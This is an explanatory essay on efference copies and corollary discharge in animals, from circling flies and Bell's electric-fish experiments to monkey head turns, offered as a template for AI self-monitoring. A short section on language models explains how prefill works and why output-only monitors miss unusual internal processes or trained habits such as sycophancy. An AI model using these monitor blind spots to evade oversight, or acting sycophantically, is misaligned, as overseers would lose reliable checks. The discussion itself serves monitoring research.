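# Efference Copies and Corollary Discharge as Templates for AI Self-Monitoring

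## Self-caused signals and the copy of a command

An efference copy is an internal copy of a movement command that an animal's nervous system sends to its own sensory pathways. The copy lets the animal predict how a movement will affect its senses, subtract that prediction from the incoming signal, and treat the remainder as coming from the outside world. Biologists gave the mechanism its modern names in 1950 and have since found related signals in animals as different as nematode worms, crickets, bats, songbirds and people.

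Researchers ask similar questions about large language models, the AI systems that write text one fragment at a time and read back everything they have written. They ask whether a model can tell its own words from words that somebody else inserted, and whether the model, or a monitor attached to it, can detect a departure from its usual internal processing. Few of these studies mention efference copies, so the comparison comes mostly from outside this research, and its value depends on details of the biology.

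### A moving eye and a moving world

When a tree slides left across someone's field of view, either the tree has moved left or the eye has turned right. The eye's light-sensitive cells respond the same way in both cases, so their signal doesn't indicate which one happened.

The terms *reafference* and *exafference* come from *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950), by the German biologists von Holst and Mittelstaedt. Reafference is sensory input caused by the animal's own action, and exafference is sensory input caused by the outside world. Physiologists of the time mostly studied reflexes, in which a stimulus produces a movement. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt wanted "a complete reversal of the usual way of looking at the system", a phrase that *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* quotes from their paper. They started from the outgoing command and asked what the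 nervous system does with the sensory input that the command causes.

Their best-known case is a fly inside a cylinder painted with vertical stripes. When the cylinder turns, the fly turns with it. This is the optomotor (or optokinetic) reflex, which keeps an animal on course when wind or a misstep turns it. But when a fly decides to turn right, it also sees the stripes move left, and the reflex should turn it back. Real flies can still turn freely. In *Reafferent control of optomotor yaw torque in Drosophila melanogaster*, Heisenberg and Wolf (1988) write that a fly that could not tell the two kinds of motion apart would be "immobilized" by its own reflex.

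Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested the obvious explanation, that the fly switches the reflex off while it moves, on the drone fly *Eristalis* (a hoverfly, though several later reviews call it a blowfly). They rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees about the long axis of the body and, as Vallortigara (2021) recounts in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, fixed it there with wax. This swapped left and right for the eyes. If the reflex were off during a voluntary turn, the swap should not have affected the turn. Instead, the fly circled continuously in whichever direction it happened to start. In darkness it moved almost normally.

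Some arithmetic shows why. If motion to the right is positive, then when the fly turns right by 10 degrees, a still world should sweep across its eyes by -10 degrees. Suppose the nervous system predicts that motion from the command and subtracts it from the motion the eyes detect. Suppose also that the reflex acts only on the difference, turning the fly in the direction the world appears to move.

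| Situation | Predicted image motion | Actual image motion | Difference | What the reflex does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly stands still, world moves right by 10 | 0 | +10 | +10 | turns the fly right, with the world |
| Fly turns right by 10, world stands still | -10 | -10 | 0 | nothing |
| Fly turns right by 10, world moves right by 4 | -10 | -6 | +4 | corrects for the world's motion only |
| Head rotated, fly turns right by 10, world stands still | -10 | +10 | +20 | turns the fly further right |

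Rotating the head changes the actual image motion from -10 to +10, so the subtraction doubles the signal it should have removed. The reflex then turns the fly further in the direction it was already turning, which produces more reversed image motion, and the cycle repeats. If the fly starts by turning left, the same thing happens in the opposite direction.

Roger Sperry, an American neuropsychologist, independently ran nearly the same experiment. In *Neural basis of the spontaneous optokinetic response produced by visual inversion* (1950), he described surgically rotating one eye of the southern swellfish by 180 degrees and blinding the other. These fish also swam in circles. To find the source of the circling, he removed the balance organs or parts of the brain, including the forebrain, the cerebellum and the optic tectum, the main visual centre of a fish's brain, according to Fukutomi and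 Carlson (2020) in *A History of Corollary Discharge*. The circling stopped only when he removed the part of the tectum that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry concluded that visual signals meet a by-product of the motor command there. He called the by-product a *corollary discharge*, since it follows from the command as a corollary follows from a theorem. In fishes and amphibians, the circling can continue indefinitely and practice corrects it little or not at all, so these animals do not readily retrain whatever prediction they use.

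### What the circling proves

The circling shows less than the textbook version suggests. It rules out a reflex that is simply off during voluntary movement, but doesn't by itself show that there is a copy of the command. According to Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, Mittelstaedt pointed out in 1951 that a turning impulse from within, added to an ordinary stabilising reflex, would produce the same behaviour.

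The algebra is short. Let *c* be the turning speed that the fly commands, *w* the speed at which it really turns, and *g* the strength of the reflex. In a normal fly the reflex opposes the turn:

*w* = *c* - *g w*, so *w* = *c* / (1 + *g*).

With the head rotated, the reflex has the opposite sign:

*w* = *c* + *g w*, so *w* = *c* / (1 - *g*).

For a command of 10 and a reflex strength of 0.5, the normal fly turns at 6.7 and the rotated one at 20. As *g* approaches 1, the second figure grows without limit, and the fly spins as fast as its legs allow. These equations contain no copy of the command. The normal fly turns a little less than commanded, but it can make up for that by commanding a larger turn. The equations also explain the result in darkness, because the reflex term drops out without image motion. The subtraction account is harder to fit to that result. Taken literally, subtracting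 a prediction of -10 from zero image motion leaves +10, which should set the fly turning, so one has to add that the comparison runs only when the eyes have something to see.

Heisenberg and Wolf got better evidence from fruit flies, using a test for which the two accounts imply different results. In the 1979 experiments they glued each fly to an instrument that measured its turning force, and moved its surroundings artificially. Occasionally a fly produced a burst of force lasting about half a second, equivalent to a quick turn in free flight. During such a burst the fly did not respond to image motion in the direction that its own turn would have caused, but it turned fast and vigorously in response to motion in the opposite direction. A plain stabilising reflex would have produced a response to both. In the 1988 experiments, shifting the pattern by as little as 0.1 degrees against the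 expected direction was enough to trigger a response, and the flies separated self-caused from external motion in under 100 milliseconds. Comparable experiments on house flies had shown no sign of this distinction, so the mechanism may not be general even among flies.

A signal that accompanies a movement may also come from receptors in the muscles and joints rather than from the command. Fukutomi and Carlson describe how physiologists separate the two. If an experimenter moves the animal's eye by hand, there is no command, so any effect on vision must come from sensory feedback. If the experimenter paralyses the eye muscles and the animal tries to look aside, there is a command but no movement, so any effect must come from a corollary discharge. Certain visual fibres in crayfish fall silent during eye movements, but they also fall silent when the experimenter moves the eye, so sensory feedback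 can explain the silence. In goldfish, some neurons in the tract that links the two halves of the tectum fired in step with flicks of the eyes, and continued to do so after paralysis. That recording, from the 1960s, may be the first of a corollary discharge, and it came from close to where Sperry had placed the discharge.

### The parts of the mechanism

Writers often treat "efference copy" and "corollary discharge" as synonyms, as Vallortigara does explicitly, but Fukutomi and Carlson make a useful distinction between them. A *corollary discharge* is any signal derived from a motor command that reaches sensory processing, where it may block, weaken or strengthen the sensory signal, or only mark the moment of the movement. An *efference copy* is a corollary discharge that serves to subtract the expected reafference. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, also prefer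 the broader term because "copy" suggests a duplicate of the final order to the muscles, whereas these signals can branch off at many levels of motor planning and arrive at many levels of sensory processing.

The word "copy" also obscures the difference between a command and its sensory result. The command for an eye movement concerns the contraction of three pairs of muscles, but the reafference is a shift of a whole pattern of light across the retina, so one cannot subtract the first from the second. Hoffmann (2018), in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, concludes that the so-called copy must already contain an anticipation of the sensory result. The mechanism that translates the command into this anticipation is usually called a *forward model*, which is a learned mapping from a command and the current state of the body to the expected result. The current state matters because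 the same command to the arm lifts an empty cup quickly and a full one slowly.

The circuit that sets the prediction against the incoming signal is the *comparator*, and the difference it forms is the *prediction error*. Write *r* for the reafference, *x* for the exafference and *p* for the forward model's prediction of *r*. The receptors deliver only the sum, *r* + *x*. The comparator forms

error = (*r* + *x*) - *p* = *x* + (*r* - *p*).

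If the prediction is perfect, the second term is zero and the error equals the outside signal. Otherwise, the error also includes the animal's misprediction, and the animal can't separate the two from the error alone.

Hoffmann reports two cases in which people make this mistake. The physician Kornmüller paralysed the eye muscles of volunteers with curare and asked them to look to the right. Their eyes stayed still, but they saw the whole scene jump to the right. In the figures used above, the prediction was -10 and the actual image motion was 0, so the difference was +10, the same as if the world had really moved to the right. Similarly, patients with polyneuritis, a nerve disease that weakens feedback from the muscles, feel a wall give way a little when they press a hand against it. Nothing outside had changed in either case. A prediction error means that prediction and signal disagree.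 Concluding that the world caused the disagreement is a further step, which biologists and psychologists call *source attribution*.

### What a language model reads back

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of *layers*, often many dozens of them. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Layers also use attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The running vector at each position is called the *residual stream*. The numbers the network computes as it processes a text, both in the residual stream and inside the layers, are its *activations*. Unlike the network's weights, which training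 has fixed, activations depend on the text.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate step, called *sampling*, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

So the model's output returns as its input, and this loop invites the comparison with reafference. Like the signal from a light receptor, the returning token contains no information about its cause. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and "Lyon" a probability of 0.001. If "Lyon" is sampled, the token enters the next step in the same form it would have had if the model had been nearly certain of it, or if a person had typed it. Chat systems mark which turns belong to the user and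 which to the model, but whoever controls the input can place text in the model's own turn, a practice called *prefill*.

The model does have a partial record, though. Through attention, later positions can read activations from the position where the model was preparing its choice. But attention in a given layer reads earlier positions only as they stood at that same depth, and the final probabilities exist only after the last layer, so later positions can't read them through attention. Most of the preparation is still readable, and a network could in principle compare it with the token that actually appeared. Experiments are needed to determine whether any model does this.

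Unlike an animal's motor command, which specifies a movement, a language model's network outputs only probabilities for the next token, and a sampling step outside the network picks one. The model can therefore produce a token that its own computation made very unlikely, so an unexpected token is weaker evidence of outside interference than it would be if the network alone determined the choice.

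### Three kinds of unexpected computation

Developers usually want self-monitoring in AI to do more than identify who wrote a word. They would also like it to detect unexpected computation inside a model. "Unexpected computation" can mean at least three different things, and a comparator would perform very differently in each case.

One is a change made from outside while the model runs, as when a researcher adds a vector to its residual stream, or an attacker or a hardware fault alters its activations. This is the closest match to exafference, since the altered numbers do not follow from the model's own processing of its input. The match is imperfect because the disturbance enters in the middle of the computation rather than through anything like a sense organ, which makes it more like stimulating a brain with an electrode than showing an animal a moving stripe.

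A comparator that checks only the output also misses an unusual process that produces an ordinary output. Asked for 36 times 14, a model may work out the product or copy the answer from a note in the prompt. It prints 504 either way, so the comparator finds a difference of zero. To separate the two cases, it would need to predict the activations themselves, precisely enough to distinguish copying from the ordinary variation between one calculation and the next.

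The last is a habitual process that nobody wanted. Suppose training has left a model with a tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user states. A forward model that learns from the system's normal behaviour will learn this tendency too, because it is at work in every conversation where an opinion comes up. It predicts -10, -10 arrives, and the difference is 0. The habit is unexpected only to the developers, and prediction error measures what is unexpected to the forward model. To catch a habitual fault, a detector would probably need a standard for how the process should behave, which a record of its usual behaviour cannot supply.

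## Electric fish and crickets: cancelling an animal's own signals

The 1950 experiments on circling flies and fish did not show what a copied command looks like inside a nervous system. Physiologists found out by recording from nerve cells while an animal issued commands. Field crickets and mormyrids, African fish that emit weak electric pulses, have proved unusually good for this. In the cricket, a single pair of cells damps its hearing while it sings. The mormyrid uses each pulse command in three pathways. One blocks the fish's own signal, another boosts it, and a third learns to subtract it.

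A mormyrid's electric organ sits at the base of its tail. The fish emits a few brief pulses per second at rest and up to about 60 when it hunts (Longtin 2019, *Learning to generalize*). It recognises other mormyrids by their pulses and locates nearby objects by the way they distort its own electric field. It can also detect the faint, slowly changing fields around worms and insects in the water without emitting a pulse. Each ability has its own type of skin receptor and its own pathway into the brain, but the fish's pulse excites all three receptor types. The fish uses the response to its own pulse to locate objects, but that response is noise when it is attending to neighbours or looking for prey.

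The drug curare paralyses the fish and silences its electric organ, but the brain keeps issuing pulse commands. In an untreated fish every command produces exactly one pulse, and an electrode next to the tail can detect the command without surgery, as Fukutomi and Carlson point out. An experimenter therefore knows when a silenced fish would have pulsed, and can deliver an artificial pulse at that moment, at another moment, or not at all. As in the paralysed goldfish, any effect of the command alone must come from a corollary discharge.

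### Blocking one's own pulse and boosting it

The receptors for communication, called Knollenorgans, are the most sensitive of the three types. Each responds to a pulse with one *spike* (a nerve impulse) at a fixed delay, almost regardless of the pulse's strength, so this pathway mainly carries information about timing. Bennett and Steinbach gave artificial pulses to mormyrids paralysed with curare while recording from a midbrain area that receives Knollenorgan signals. The area responded except when a pulse fell in a narrow window shortly after the fish's command, when the fish's own pulse would have arrived.

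Anatomists later traced the connections. The command nucleus, a group of cells in the hindbrain, triggers each pulse. Through a chain of two relay nuclei, it also excites a small group of inhibitory cells that act on the first brain station of the Knollenorgan pathway. Bell and Grant recorded from inside the cells at that station and worked out that the inhibitory cells fire just before the spike from the receptor arrives, so the spike has no effect. When a neighbour pulses, the inhibitory cells stay silent and the spike gets through.

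This is a gate that uses the time of the pulse but doesn't predict its size or shape. The fish misses any neighbour's pulse that falls within the same window. But the window is short and signals outside it pass unchanged, so cells further along can still measure the waveforms that identify a neighbour and the intervals between pulses that indicate what it is doing.

The inhibition has to be timed correctly, and the correct timing changes with the length of the fish's pulse. Testosterone can lengthen the pulse over a few days, and pulses can also lengthen with age, according to WashU's *New research reveals how brains update their predictions* (2026). NeuroPrep's *This fish recognizes its own electrical signals even during hormonal voice changes* describes an experiment in which one group of fish received testosterone and the other only the carrier substance. The treated fish produced longer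 pulses, and the responses of their Knollenorgans shifted accordingly. Inhibition with the old timing would have missed part of the response.

Jarzyna and co-workers (2026) asked how the brain keeps the inhibition timed to the pulse. They compared fish with short and long pulses, including hormone-treated fish and different species, and recorded along the whole path from the command to the inhibition. Neuroscience News' *Single Brain Hub Coordinates Sensory Predictions Across Changing Bodies* reports that the adjustment converges on one nucleus, the second of the two relays. That relay also feeds the pathway for locating objects, so a shift in its timing would presumably reach both pathways. The gate is fixed in that it always blocks, but its timing can change over days.

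Object location depends on a different receptor, the mormyromast. An object that conducts electricity better than water makes a "bright spot" of stronger current on the skin, and a poorer conductor makes a dark one. Mormyromasts signal these differences through the delay and number of their spikes, so the brain needs the timing of the pulse to interpret them. Zipser and Bennett recorded from cells in the *electrosensory lobe*, the hindbrain region where these signals arrive, and found stronger responses to stimuli that came 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command. The corollary discharge here excites *granule cells*, small cells that pass on the receptors' signals. Neither the block nor the boost subtracts anything, so neither counts as an efference copy in the narrow sense. The pathway for locating objects also has a learned subtraction, but it happens in the cells after the granule cells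 and resembles the one in the pathway for finding prey.

Fukutomi and Carlson treat other fishes' pulses as noise for object location, which suggests that the boost lets through only the fish's own pulse. Recordings in *Collective Sensing in Electric Fish*, from neuroscientist Nathaniel Sawtell's group at Columbia University, are evidence against a strict version of this idea. The group varied the strength of an artificial pulse, as a nearby object would. They delivered it either 4.5 milliseconds after the command, when the fish's own pulse would arrive, or at other delays, when it could only belong to a neighbour. The lobe's output cells encoded the strength about equally well in both cases. Information from neighbours' pulses therefore still leaves the lobe, whatever the boost does at the granule cells, and the fish may be able to use it to sense objects.

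### The cricket that sings without making a sound

A male field cricket rubs its forewings together to produce chirps of about 100 decibels, two or three times a second and often for hours. Its ears, which are on its front legs, don't become less sensitive while it sings. *Pulses, patterns and paths* (Hedwig, 2006) describes measurements in which a singing cricket's eardrums vibrated four to five times as strongly as they did to an outside sound of 90 decibels. Any protection from its own song must therefore come from inside the nervous system.

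A cricket that heard its own song at full strength would presumably become partly deaf to other sounds. Poulet and Hedwig (2003), in *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket*, played a test sound to resting crickets and recorded from a neuron that carries sound information to the brain. The neuron responded with bursts of 5.6 spikes on average, but this fell to 4.4 when a loud imitation of the cricket's own song preceded the quieter test sound.

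To find out what happens during singing, Poulet and Hedwig injected a song-triggering drug into the cricket's brain and compared three preparations. In the first, crickets had both wings and sang normally. In the second, they had lost one forewing, so they moved the remaining wing but made no sound. In the third, the experimenters cut the nerves to and from the body, so the isolated nervous system produced the song's motor pattern without any movement. Physiologists call this *fictive* singing, and it corresponds to the silenced fish that still issues pulse commands.

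In crickets that sang silently, a song-like sound played between chirps produced about five spikes at a rate of 337 per second. During a chirp, the same sound produced only one or two, at 97 per second. The cricket made no sound, so its own song couldn't have masked the stimulus. But the wing still moved, and sense organs that respond to wing movement might have caused the inhibition.

Here the two tests for sensory feedback gave opposite answers for two signals in the same neurons. In about 30% of the silent singers, the neurons also received some *excitation* during chirps. Moving a wing by hand produced the same excitation, even in crickets without ears, and it never appeared on its own during fictive chirps. It was sensory feedback. The small inhibitory voltage changes, by contrast, persisted during fictive singing in four of five recordings from each of the two neurons studied, when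 there was no wing movement to sense. They came from the command side. (The hand-movement test had already worked the other way round in dogfish, where nerve fibres that inhibit the water-flow sensors in the skin fire when the fish swims but stay silent when an experimenter moves it.)

Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, identified the cell that dampens a cricket's hearing while it sings, which goes further than showing that a signal accompanies the command to sing. This *corollary discharge interneuron* receives its input in the part of the nervous system that contains the wing motor neurons, and fires in time with the song without helping to generate it. Its fibre runs the length of the nervous system and connects directly to cells of the auditory pathway, according to the University of Cambridge's *Corollary discharge mechanism during singing*. It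 weakens the output of the fibres from the ear and also inhibits the neurons that receive that output.

Poulet and Hedwig recorded with one electrode in this interneuron and another in an auditory neuron. Activating the interneuron reduced the auditory neuron's activity, and silencing it during singing removed the inhibition, so the interneuron is both sufficient and necessary for the inhibition. Few claims about corollary discharge in any animal are based on both activating and silencing a single identified cell.

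The result holds for hearing only. Singing also stirs the air around the cricket, and wind-sensitive hairs on two appendages at its rear normally trigger an escape. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that the main neuron of this escape pathway responded to wind 40 to 95% less during fictive chirps than between them. The auditory interneuron has branches in the right place to cause this inhibition, but raising or abolishing its activity changed neither the size nor the timing of the inhibition. Its spikes would also arrive too late, because they take 10 to 15 milliseconds to reach the rear of the body and the inhibition starts as the wings open. So crickets must have at least one more corollary discharge pathway, through cells that Schöneich and Hedwig did not identify.

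Schöneich and Hedwig also noticed that wind suppresses the auditory interneuron. In one cricket, repeated puffs cut its activity from 4.7 spikes per sound pulse to 2.1. They suggest that a cricket hears better, even while singing, when moving air may mean a predator is close.

### Bell's pairing experiment

Blocking would not work for the fish's sense of prey. *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* (Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell, 2019) reports that the *ampullary receptors*, which detect the weak fields of other animals, respond to the fish's own pulse in a rising and falling pattern for about 200 milliseconds. At five pulses per second, that is the entire interval between pulses, so blocking the full response would block the receptors' signals continuously. The fish needs to remove its own contribution and keep the rest, as von Holst and Mittelstaedt had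 proposed.

Curtis Bell showed that it does, in a curarised fish whose commands he could record. He recorded spikes from a single cell in the part of the electrosensory lobe that serves the ampullary receptors.

1. At the start, the fish issued its commands and no pulse followed. The commands had no visible effect on the cell.
2. Bell then let each command trigger an artificial electric pulse. The cell responded to each pulse with a pause in its firing and then a burst.
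3. He continued the pairing for several minutes. The pause and the burst shrank until little of either remained, although the stimulus was the same.
4. He switched the artificial pulse off. The cell now responded to the command alone, and the response was roughly the original one turned upside down, with extra spikes where the pause had been and fewer where the burst had been.
5. With no pulse to accompany the commands, the inverted response faded too.

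Fatigue could explain why the response shrank in step 3, but not why it was inverted in step 4. During the pairing, the command must have come to produce its own signal, equal and opposite to the effect of the pulse. Bell called this signal a *negative image*. While the pulse was present, the two cancelled and the recording showed almost nothing. When the pulse was removed, the negative image remained and appeared as the inverted response.

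Bell's stimulator produced the pulses that the cell learned to cancel, while the fish's electric organ was silent. The pulses followed the fish's commands at a constant delay, which was enough for the cell to learn to cancel them.

### The anti-Hebbian rule

The command is brief, but the response to be cancelled lasts up to 200 milliseconds. Before reaching the lobe, the corollary discharge passes through cells that spread it out in time. It arrives along thousands of thin *parallel fibres*, which fire at different delays after the command, so the lobe has a signal for every moment when it may need to cancel something. The cells that receive these fibres also receive the input from the skin. They resemble the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, a brain region important for the fine control of movement.

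Learning takes place at the connections, or *synapses*, between the parallel fibres and these cells. Under the Hebbian rule, a synapse strengthens when its input helps to make the receiving cell fire. In slices of tissue, Bell and his co-workers found an opposite, *anti-Hebbian* rule, in which a synapse weakened if its input came shortly before a certain type of spike in the receiving cell and strengthened if its input came after.

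A simplified version fits in two lines. Let *c*ᵢ(*t*) be the signal on parallel fibre *i* at time *t* after the command, and *w*ᵢ the strength of its synapse, measured from a baseline so that it can be negative:

output(*t*) = input(*t*) + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *c*ᵢ(*t*)

change in *w*ᵢ after each command = -η Σₜ *c*ᵢ(*t*) output(*t*)

The weighted sum in the first line is the negative image. The second line lowers each weight in proportion to the output that coincides with its signal, or raises it if that output is negative. η sets the speed of learning. The rule needs no separate record of what the fish's own pulse should feel like, because the cell's output is the prediction error. Output × *c*ᵢ is the slope of half the squared output with respect to *w*ᵢ, so each small step moves the weights towards the values that minimise the squared output, as far as the command-timed signals allow.

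Suppose that at one moment after the command, one fibre's signal is 1, the fish's own pulse contributes an input of 8, and η is one half. After the first command the output is 8, so the weight falls by 4. The next output is 8 - 4 = 4, so the weight falls by another 2, and so on. An external signal of 3 accompanies the fifth through eighth commands.

| Command | Self-caused input | External input | Negative image | Output |
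|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | -4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | -6 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | -7 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | -7.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | -9.25 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | -10.1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | -10.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | -10.8 | -2.8 |

Before any learning, the external signal would have raised the output from 8 to 11, which is easy to miss if the cell's firing varies a little. On the fifth command it raises the output from 0.5 to 3.5, a sevenfold increase. But it then arrives with every command, so by the eighth the rule has removed almost all of its effect as well. When the signal stops, the output drops to -2.8, the same kind of inverted trace that Bell saw when he switched off his stimulator.

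So the circuit separates signals by whether they are consistently timed to the command, whatever their cause. This is usually good enough for a wild fish. A worm's electric field isn't timed to the fish's pulses, so it averages out over many commands and has little effect on the weights. Because the fish's own contribution is timed to the command, the negative image can adjust when something in the surroundings changes that contribution.

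Other animals have similar circuits. Skates use one to cancel the electrical effects of their own breathing. In mice, neurons at the first auditory station of the brain came to respond less to a sound that experimenters had tied to the animal's licking, but still encoded outside sounds during licking. Fukutomi and Carlson warn that some of these circuits may learn from sensory feedback about the movement rather than from the command. Experiments on paralysed mormyrids rule that out for the fish's pulse.

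### From slow pulses to fast ones

Until 2019, every study of the negative image used fish that issued about five commands per second, the normal rate in a paralysed mormyrid. A fish can switch abruptly to 60 per second when it starts looking for food. The receptors' responses to successive pulses then overlap, so a negative image that worked for isolated pulses might be wrong at the higher rate.

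Dempsey and colleagues controlled the rate by stimulating the command pathway electrically. They paired commands with artificial pulses at 10 per second for 10 to 20 minutes, and then tested the lobe's output cells at higher rates that had played no part in the learning. As a benchmark, they trained other cells at every rate on which they tested them. They measured the power remaining in the response after learning, as a share of its power before:

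| Test rate | Learning at 10 per second only (17 cells) | Learning at every tested rate (12 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 40 per second | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 60 per second | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Cancellation learned at the slow rate worked about as well at 60 pulses per second as cancellation learned at 60, though neither worked very well. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a remaining power of 0.34 means roughly 58% of the response's amplitude was still there, and 0.63 means 79%. Longer training might have removed more. When the pulses came without a command, the cells responded as strongly as before, which again rules out fatigue.

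It is harder to explain why the learning transfers at all. Dempsey and colleagues simulated the circuit with about 20,000 granule cells and an anti-Hebbian rule. The simulated cell did better than real cells at 10 commands per second when trained at that rate, but it subtracted far too much at 60. When they trained it at both rates, it coped with both, so the circuit could represent the right answer but had failed to generalise.

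One remedy came from machine learning, where the same problem is called *overfitting*. With thousands of fibres, many different sets of weights produce the same negative image at the trained rate, and some rely on large weights for a few unusual fibres that behave differently at other rates. *Regularisation* discourages such solutions. In the simulation, regularisation was a steady decay of each weight towards a common baseline, and Dempsey and colleagues shortened its time constant from 1,000 seconds to 10.

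The decay makes the cancellation less accurate. In the worked example, suppose the weight also loses 5% of its size after every command. Learning and decay balance when half the output equals 5% of the weight, or 0.5 × output = 0.05 × (8 - output), so the output settles at about 0.73 instead of zero. This fits the finding that real cells cancel less completely at the trained rate than a simulated cell with almost no decay.

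Stronger decay improved the simulation, but it still performed worse than the fish. Dempsey and colleagues had also wrongly assumed that each command in a rapid series sets off the same burst of spikes in the fibres that excite the granule cells, so the simulated granule cells grew more and more excited as the series went on. Recordings from 28 real granule cells showed no such build-up. The fibres drop one or more spikes per burst at 40 or 60 commands per second, and their total effect declines slightly over the series. The response of the ampullary receptors to a rapid series of pulses also declines slightly.

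The simulated cell needed both changes to generalise about as well as the real ones. This is probably because the decay keeps the weights similar to one another, so the negative image stays close to the average of the command signals, and this average happens to change with the pulse rate in much the same way as the signal it has to cancel. Dempsey and colleagues recorded this matching rate dependence directly, but they had no direct evidence that the fish's synapses decay in this way. They also tested only an abrupt change from one steady rate to another, whereas free-swimming fish vary their intervals constantly.

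### Swimming fish and a wiring map

Outside the laboratory, the fish's posture varies as well as its pulse rate. When the fish bends its tail, the electric organ moves relative to the skin, so the same command produces a different pattern of stimulation. Sawtell's group later recorded underwater from freely moving fish, in work on sensory filtering that Columbia's Zuckerman Institute presents in *Mental Landscapes*. Those experiments and simulations indicate that the lobe combines motor signals with electrosensory feedback to form predictions that suit the context. The forward model of a swimming fish is therefore richer than the one in the paralysed preparation, where only the command varies, and some of its predictions depend partly on the senses whose input they help to cancel.

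In September 2026 the group and its collaborators published a map of the lobe's wiring, made with electron microscopy. Earlier recordings had shown that some of the lobe's cells learn quickly and others slowly, for no obvious reason. The map showed that the lobe always pairs the fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones, as Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports in *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*. Salomon Muller, one of the study's lead authors, explains that the fast cells are more vulnerable to random noise, while the slow cells provide stability and help cancel consistent interference.

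In the worked example, a larger η cancels self-caused input faster but leaves a larger false trace after an external signal. If a cell has fully learned the self-caused input of 8 and an external signal of 3 arrives once, an η of one half shifts the weight by 1.5, and the next command leaves a false trace of -1.5. With η at one twentieth, the false trace is only -0.15, but the cell needs about 40 commands to bring the original 8 below 1, instead of four.

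## Eye and head movements in monkeys

The mormyrid's negative image requires only a constant delay between command and pulse. A monkey's balance system has a stricter requirement. It suppresses the signal from a voluntary head turn only when feedback from the neck matches what the command should have produced. Monkeys also have a corollary discharge that accompanies each rapid eye movement. The brain uses it to keep track of where the eyes point, not to cancel a signal.

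### Active and passive head turns

Balance organs in the inner ear sense rotation of the head. Their nerve fibres respond in the same way whether a monkey turns its own head or an experimenter turns it, according to *Neural substrates of perception in the vestibular thalamus during natural self-motion*. Neurons one connection later, in the *vestibular nuclei* of the brainstem, respond differently in the two cases. A neuron's sensitivity is the number of spikes per second it adds for each degree per second of head rotation. Brooks, Carriot and Cullen (2015), in *Learning to expect the unexpected*, measured an average sensitivity of 0.46 in 20 of these brainstem neurons when a turntable rotated the monkey, and 0.13 when the monkey made the movement itself. At a head speed of 170 degrees per second, those sensitivities correspond to about 78 and 22 extra spikes per second.

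Some of these neurons drive reflexes that steady the body after a slip or a push. At full strength, those reflexes would oppose every voluntary head turn, just as the optomotor reflex would have opposed the fly's turns. But another reflex keeps the gaze steady by turning the eyes against the rotation of the head, and it has to work during voluntary turns too. Zobeiri and Cullen (2024), in *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information*, point out that weakening the output of the receptor fibres, as the cricket does, would deprive the eye reflex of its input. The suppression therefore has to happen deeper in the nervous system, and only in some pathways.

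The suppression of self-generated motion signals is also selective. Brooks and Cullen (2013), in *The primate cerebellum selectively encodes unexpected self-motion*, showed that when a monkey turns its head while a turntable rotates its whole body, neurons in the cerebellum respond to the motion caused by the turntable but respond little to the monkey's own head turn. If the brain simply blocked all motion signals during voluntary movement, these neurons would not have responded to the turntable either.

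### When the command is not enough

A copy of the neck command does not seem to inhibit the vestibular neurons directly. Kathleen Cullen's laboratory tested this by clamping the monkey's head and showing the animal targets far to one side. Monkeys normally turn the head along with a large eye movement, so the neck muscles pushed against the clamp about as hard as they do at the start of a free turn. Direct inhibition should have lowered the neurons' firing rate, but the rate did not change significantly. It averaged 69 spikes per second while the eyes were still, and 64 and 67 during attempted turns to either side.

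The laboratory then separated the command, the feedback from the neck and the motion of the head in space:

| Situation | Neck command | Feedback from the neck | Head motion in space | Effect on vestibular neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turntable rotates the whole monkey | no | none | yes | full response |
| Body turns under a stationary head | no | yes, without a command | none | no significant change |
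| Monkey strains against the clamp | yes | not what a turn would produce | none | no significant change |
| Monkey strains against the clamp while the turntable rotates it | yes | not what a turn would produce | yes | full response |
| Monkey turns its head freely | yes | as expected | yes | response falls by about 70% |
| Monkey turns its head while the turntable rotates it the other way | yes | as expected | little | cancellation signal appears |

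The last situation works like switching off Bell's stimulator. The neck moves normally, but the turntable removes most of the head's motion in space, so there is little vestibular input to cancel and the cancellation signal appears alone. This was hard to record because the turntable moved on only a tenth of the trials, in random order so that the monkeys could not anticipate it, and it unsettled them enough that they often shook their heads afterwards. The experimenters managed to keep recording from eight neurons long enough to test them.

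Neither the command nor the neck feedback has an effect alone, but together they produce the cancellation, so it can't be the sum of two separate effects. Somewhere the brain must compare the feedback with what the command should have produced, and release the cancellation signal when they match. This also fits the result with combined motion. When a turntable rotates the whole body while the monkey turns its head, the angle between head and body still changes as the monkey commanded. The neck feedback therefore matches, and the signal cancels only the motion the monkey produced itself.

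Cullen's laboratory gave a monkey a steering wheel that rotated its head and body together. Although the monkey caused and controlled the rotation, its vestibular neurons responded as fully as if someone else had been steering. Steering required no neck movement, so there was neither a neck command nor matching feedback. At least at this level of the brain, the response is not reduced just because the monkey causes the movement and knows that it does.

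### Loading the head

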